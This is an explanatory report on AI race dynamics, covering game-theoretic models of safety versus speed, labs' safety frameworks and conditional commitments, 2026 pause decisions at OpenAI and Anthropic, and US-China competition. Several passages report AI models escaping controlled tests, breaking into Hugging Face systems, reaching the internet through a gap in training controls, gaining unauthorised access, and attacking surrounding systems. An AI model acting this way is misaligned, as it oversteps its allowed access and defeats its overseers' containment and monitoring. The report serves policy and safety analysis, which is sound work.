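Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so its victory would be worth less than 0.3. If it accepts defeat, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth 0.3 on average, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win with a level just under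 0.4, and that victory would be worth more than the 0.35 it would get on average by losing.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous. With a lead of 0.1, the leader in the example would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when the maximum capability is 2, which is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

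| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

The top row shows the effect of extra teams most clearly. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins. Each of two identical teams wins half the time, but each of five wins only a fifth of the time, so the added danger matters less to each team and every team cuts safety further. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents than against one.

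Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has more reason to cut back on safety. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams knowing every team's capability can be safer than each knowing only its own, but only when enmity between them is low and dropping precautions gives a large advantage.

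These results depend on a single finish line and a single decision about safety, so no team can watch another cut corners and respond. The model also fixes how much speed a team gains by giving up safety, although better testing methods might let teams work safely with less loss of speed. Nobody has measured enmity or the maximum capability for real companies, so the percentages illustrate how the factors interact and do not estimate actual risk.

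Enmity depends partly on how the winner's gains are divided. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a rule under which the winner gives away a fixed share of its profits. If all the teams promised half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, enmity would fall by half. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk falls from 42% to 23%, as the table shows. The benefit is smaller if the teams care less about the causes, and disappears if they do not expect the winner to pay.

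### More companies and shorter races

In several other models, more competitors also mean more risk, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger part of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

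When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe but keep building. It also gives them a reason to support rules that bind all firms, whatever they think about the public interest.

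Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. The effect of fragmentation depends on the assumption that firms share a fixed pool of resources, which fits a shortage of chips or researchers better than a case where each new company brings its own.

The length of the race also matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start by following them and then copy what their opponent did last. Ignoring the rules makes a developer faster but may cause a setback that wipes out its earnings.

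Suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is close and far larger than any earnings along the way. If everyone is unsafe, everyone reaches the prize 1.5 times as quickly, so developers as a group do better by being safe only if the chance of a setback is above 33%. An individual developer has a stronger reason to be unsafe. Setbacks aside, a developer facing a safe opponent wins the whole prize if it is unsafe and half if it is safe. Facing an unsafe opponent, it wins half if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. If it is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe is the better choice only when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but the population moves towards unsafe behaviour.

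Han and colleagues find that, below 33%, safety rules would make developers worse off on average. In very long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe strategies spread more easily, and the researchers suggest that policy should sometimes encourage risk. Both conclusions count only developers' payoffs, so they could change if a setback also harmed the public. The population of imitators also poorly represents the handful of companies at the frontier. In a later version of the model, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues gave a few developers many more competitors than the rest, which made unsafe behaviour less common under almost all conditions (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020). A regulator might then achieve a lot by influencing those few developers.

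### Staying level with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). They can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each company's capability grows at the speed it chooses, while safety knowledge, which includes technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1.

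There is no danger while both companies stay at or below this safety threshold. Once the more capable company exceeds it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing above the threshold does not remove this risk immediately, because the existing AI remains dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability rises, so both earn more if they advance together. Suppose both companies start at the threshold and earn 1 a year. Suppose also that profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed.

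If both companies pace, they advance at half speed, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no hazard. Those profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, today. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but a constant hazard *h* may end them at any time. The hazard lowers their value in the same way as a higher discount rate, so they are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*). Pacing and racing are worth the same when *h* is 0.05, a risk of about 5% a year. Racing would be worth 20 with no hazard and about 6.7 with a hazard of 0.10.

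The break-even hazard equals the growth in profits when both companies race (0.10) multiplied by the gap between racing speed and safety speed (0.5). The discount rate cancels out if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, patient companies have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

Above the break-even hazard, both companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but they may still race. Suppose the 10% growth is the 16% a company gains from its own progress minus the 6% it loses to its rival's, and the hazard is 0.06. Joint pacing is then worth 10 to each company, and joint racing about 9.1.

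If a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races slowed to the speed of safety for two years, it would give up as much progress as it makes in one year of racing and avoid at most 0.12 of accumulated hazard. The lost progress would lower its later profits by about 16%, so slowing alone is not worthwhile. If both companies gave up the same progress, each would lose 16% but regain 6% because its rival was weaker, and the net loss of 10% would be worth accepting to avoid a hazard of 0.12. A company level with its rival has even less reason to slow alone, because the rival would go above the threshold anyway.

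| Yearly hazard in the example | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| From 0.05 to 0.08 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.08 | Pacing only |

The upper limit of 0.08 is the 16% multiplied by the same speed gap of 0.5. Above this limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. The middle range exists only because one company's progress reduces the other's profits, and it widens as that reduction grows. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of racing speed, the limits would fall to 0.025 and 0.04, because pacing would reduce growth by less.

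In the middle range, as in the assurance game, the mathematics does not determine which equilibrium the companies will reach. They can sustain pacing if each expects the other to race for ever after any breach, or if the leader slows to let the follower catch up and both then pace. But if safety knowledge is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

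Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new capability only when a company deploys it, some time after developing it. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Under their formula, companies in the example can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 3.9 years if the hazard is 0.06, but only about eight months if it is 0.052. Below 0.05 they cannot sustain it even without a delay, and above 0.08 they can sustain it however long the delay. The companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators report on internal models.

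This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing rivals' capabilities raised the risk. In a single race, such knowledge mainly helps a team decide when to take risks, but in a continuing race it also lets companies detect and punish a rival that stops holding back, which makes restraint safer. Openness is therefore more useful when companies have time to respond to what they learn.

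Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the real hazard, and the numbers in the example are invented. The companies in their model cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it, and they always know where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The version with hidden progress also assumes that only deployed AI creates risk, so it leaves out the dangers of internal use. The companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and any concern for the public would make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is closer to that case because it models two countries considering a moratorium.

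### Why racing labs go so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab has a better chance of winning if it arrives earlier. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the value of all of them, but a lab that adds to this danger counts only the harm to itself.

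In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Going slower leaves more time to build up safety knowledge before AI becomes most dangerous, but also means spending longer at each level of danger. With the numbers Gan chooses, slower development is safer overall.

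| Forces acting on each lab | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule for all labs) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, the labs choose one research share for everyone. They accept another month of delay if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is what they lose by being paid a month later. A racing lab that delays would also lose some of its chance of winning the prize, a loss equal to another 2.5 points. Since it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, it slows down only if the benefit to everyone is at least three times its total loss of 2.75 points, or about 8.3 points.

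Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because each force multiplies the other's effect. Its average share over the two orders is 65%.

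Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 69 months is a result of the model and depends on all these choices.

If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the hazard externality does. If the chance is below about 12%, or the racing takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, can produce the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

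The common rule may not be best for society either. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so the model understates what they would lose by delaying. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to other people and the benefits they would miss during a delay. Under a rule limited to 12 months of delay, takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, so even this much shorter slowdown would remove a large part of the risk.

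Adding labs speeds up the race in this model too. Two labs would take almost 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. Labs offset part of the benefit of better safety work by racing faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

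If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the 69-month pace without any rule requiring it. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring the prize closer and raise the danger for every lab in the same proportion, so each would weigh the full hazard against the full gain.

Real publication is far from this ideal because it usually comes late, labs keep some findings private, and foreign companies that take no part in the arrangement can read whatever appears. Gan also treats catastrophe as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The model therefore leaves out criminal misuse of what labs publish, which is one of the main objections to releasing open weights.

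### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs adopts the very low research share that the common rule would require, while the others remain free to choose. The two rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the one lab slows less and spends 10% on research, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

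When one lab shows restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, but they may speed up if the prize is smaller. In the main example, the prize is at the boundary between these cases, so a very small act of restraint would have almost no effect on rivals.

Most of the 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown. The model assigns each lab a third of the hazard, so a lab that almost stops removes almost a third. If the rivals did not respond, the chance would still fall to about 61%. The result depends on how much of the hazard comes from the lab that slows. A lab responsible for a tenth of it would reduce the risk much less by slowing alone, and a clear leader might reduce it more.

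The labs in this calculation choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot see a competitor slow down, conclude that it is serious and then slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown can lead to lasting joint pacing when the hazard is in the middle range and the follower is willing to pace after catching up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safer development. If real companies respond this way, the 27% is too low, but a company that slows down would get no such response from a rival that always races.

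## Promises to hold a model back and the conditions attached

A company that expects its rivals to race gains little by slowing down once a dangerous model is ready. It may still gain by promising years in advance to slow down, because its staff then have a reason to build safeguards in time and other companies may copy the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published such promises in documents known as safety frameworks.

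In a safety framework, a company sets a capability threshold, describes how it will test whether a model has reached it, and commits to adding safeguards or stopping if the model has. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

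The test is often the hardest part of such a promise to get right. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

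### The pause pledge and its revision

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

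Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived, and that governments had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

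Competition was also a reason Anthropic withdrew its pledge. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a world in which careful developers pause, careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this had not happened yet. It therefore withdrew the pledge before having to give up anything large to keep it. The safeguards required until then, mainly filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, had come at what the company called a reasonable cost.

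The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a safety promise that its maker may relax in stated circumstances, such as when a rival releases a model without similar safeguards. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind came closest to one in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer applies them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix on competitors, which the July version keeps.

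| Clause | Condition | Consequence | If the facts about rivals are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, it announces the change and it stays more protective than the rival | Full safeguards still apply |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | The company may not adopt some measures either | The company decides |
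| Anthropic, February 2026, when ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or has lost its lead | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, February 2026, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Anthropic must match their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary | No duty to delay |

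OpenAI's promise still applies when the company is unsure about its rivals, because it must confirm that one has been careless before relaxing the promise. Anthropic doesn't have to delay in that case, because its two duties to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors. Neither duty covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

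As an added check, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by the low marginal risk of its models. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

The 2026 revision was also less of a break than it may seem, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic nonetheless describes the earlier policy as applying whatever other developers did. The larger change in 2026 was that restraint became the exception and depended on evidence about rivals.

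### Whether such clauses help

The argument for these clauses is that a promise helps nobody if it ruins only the company that keeps it. If a rival sells an equally capable model without filters, criminals will use that one. The careful company loses customers, and with them the money and influence it might have used to make AI safer. A company that foresees this may also refuse to promise anything, or make a promise too vague to break. An explicit clause at least lets outsiders see when the company is using the exception.

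How well this argument works depends on the danger. A second unprotected model may add little harm from misuse once criminals have the first, but each model that acts against its developer's wishes is a separate source of danger. If a rival contains its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) badly, OpenAI's agents are no less likely to break out. It is therefore hard to justify a clause that lets a company relax the safeguards it uses during its own training and testing because rivals are careless.

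The main argument against the clauses is that if every company has one, the first to defect frees all the others from their promises. Suppose a company has five rivals and each has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one rival does so and the company's promise lapses within the year, even though each rival is quite likely to behave well. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the offender limits the damage, but it is easy to meet if the offender is very careless.

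Companies may also copy the exception more readily than the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regarded the February revision as a broken commitment, and some concluded that all laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. They asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. When Anthropic wrote the original policy, it had hoped other companies would adopt similar commitments. It had some success, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

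Conditions can also help safety. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on each player's threat to stop cooperating if the other does, and an unconditional promise would remove that threat. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is close to a strategy of cooperating as long as others do. It works only if several companies make the same promise and each can see whether the others are keeping it.

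### The Astra case

OpenAI's framework was first tested at the Critical level in August 2026. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. An unreleased model called Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's evaluations soon suggested that it was better at such attacks than any model the company had sold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to only the night before.

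OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. Work that met the controls could continue under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring slower development until the right safeguards were in place, while Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause. Both descriptions fit a duty to halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Under such a duty, a company that can specify safeguards quickly need not halt for long, and OpenAI announced its controls together with its finding.

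On 18 August OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much the pause cost. It gave a figure only for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing continues after a pause ends. Experts told Fortune that investigating the July incident probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, an estimate that excludes the pause and lost sales.

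It is not clear how much of the slowdown the framework caused. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause came after the July incident and was meant to allow time to strengthen the training systems. The company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. The framework did affect the company's conduct, since the Critical finding led directly to extra controls on Astra, but the most visible pause might well have happened without the framework. By 18 August OpenAI had announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

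OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
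| Refused disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, in a simulation without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so OpenAI had to judge whether 91.5% was enough. The company added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity and expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

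Astra was on general sale by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of trusted partners, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to give more defenders access later. A spokesperson said the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Limiting the features also cost OpenAI sales for cyber defence, which it regards as an important source of revenue. Demand for the rest of the product used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

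The framework therefore delayed and narrowed a valuable release, so it was not an empty promise. The case does not show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build, or if a rival launched an equivalent model during the wait.

### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

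This pause was shorter than the August one but covered more. It began because an assumption in OpenAI's written safety argument for the run failed. The argument had relied on the model having no live internet access, and on monitoring to catch any successful attempt to get it. No capability threshold triggered the pause, because Astra had already crossed the highest one and OpenAI had already declared its safeguards adequate for release.

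OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer would then need positive evidence to continue, rather than continuing until a test gives it reason to stop, as it does under a threshold. The September failure also shows the limit of the method, since a written argument can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI later removed one of the weak points by ending all internet access during frontier training.

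OpenAI has since described its decision to pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not published an estimate of the disadvantage, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the revenue at stake.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic published a risk report on its own models. The company concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic had also reported incidents in which staff mistakenly left models connected to the internet during tests and the models gained unauthorised access to systems.

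According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The gap weakens any argument that depends on the company following its own safeguards. Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests could no longer measure how capable the models had become.

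AI that automates research and speeds up its own development could advance too quickly for any other safeguard to keep up. The July version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI, as opposed to extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

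The evaluation organisation METR read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was that progress had accelerated by a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

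METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR estimate that capabilities in October were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of twice the earlier pace lies well inside that range, so careful people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the company had crossed it.

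Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. As the policy allows, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Under the February text, the company planned to respond with ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors were containing the risk. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had crossed one of its most serious thresholds and sell shares to the public nine days later.

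### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

At both companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for its commercial success. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public when they made the August decisions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Such interests can matter even if nobody lies, because when the evidence allows a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a company can sincerely prefer the reading that lets it continue.

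The two cases do not show a simple bias towards denial. OpenAI warned about Astra before it was sure, and Anthropic declared its threshold met shortly before its share sale, when bad news could have cost it money. Other interests may have encouraged openness. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a known risk, and employees who distrust its judgement can leave. Announcing that a model has dangerous abilities may also attract customers who want a powerful one. Anthropic's August wording is better evidence of a problem, because the public version conveyed more certainty than the private one.

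Outside reviewers can correct this only as far as the company lets them. When reviewers assessed the misalignment section of the same risk report earlier, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked only from the report itself. METR had much wider access for its November work and won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be true, and could even be a safety reason,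 but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for a conclusion that METR considers highly uncertain.

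## National advantage as a reason to release or withhold

Just as Anthropic worries about helping rival developers, governments fear that another state will overtake them in AI. They give this fear as a reason to build models quickly, sell them widely and sometimes keep them secret, though these aims can conflict.

A company profits from a commercial lead by selling access to its model, but a state can gain a strategic advantage (a military, intelligence or economic edge over another state) from a model that nobody sells. If a model can find flaws in a foreign navy's software, its military value is highest while that navy cannot use it to find and repair the same flaws. A government would want its developers to build such a model quickly and keep it from the public. The same government might want a model that makes factories more productive to go on sale immediately, because the economic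 gain comes from people using it.

A company can lose its commercial lead without its country losing ground to rivals. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the position of the United States relative to China hardly changes. A pause that would greatly harm one American developer may therefore only slightly weaken the country's position, as long as another American developer stays at the frontier.

### The argument that America cannot pause

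On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US talks with China on AI, argued against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead. Five days later, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026, has used the argument mainly against regulation. *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) reports his warning that excessive rules could harm American innovation when the race is so close. A year later Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and gave much the same warning (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told OpenAI and Anthropic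 that they were free to slow down on their own, and objected only to their requests for an exemption from competition law and for a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's version, because a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

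The full argument needs four claims:

- Chinese developers are so close behind that a pause would cost the United States its lead.
- They would not slow down if the Americans did.
- The country that leads will gain lasting power over the other.
- Releasing the best models widely helps the United States stay ahead.

Without the claim about wide release, the argument supports fast development but gives no reason to put a finished model on sale.

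### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three months to more than a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

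The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares downloadable models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

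In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that seemed to narrow the gap sharply. Across the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead that US policymakers relied on might have collapsed. But Moonshot chose which results to publish, Fable 5 still led on most of the benchmarks, and OpenAI released the stronger Astra in September.

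These comparisons also cover only released models. If an American company keeps its best model private for three more months, the measured gap shrinks, even though its researchers know just as much and its government may already be using the model. A state's real lead could therefore be longer than estimated. Chinese developers may hold models back too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July meeting where participants noted that commercial pressure was pushing Chinese companies towards staged releases.

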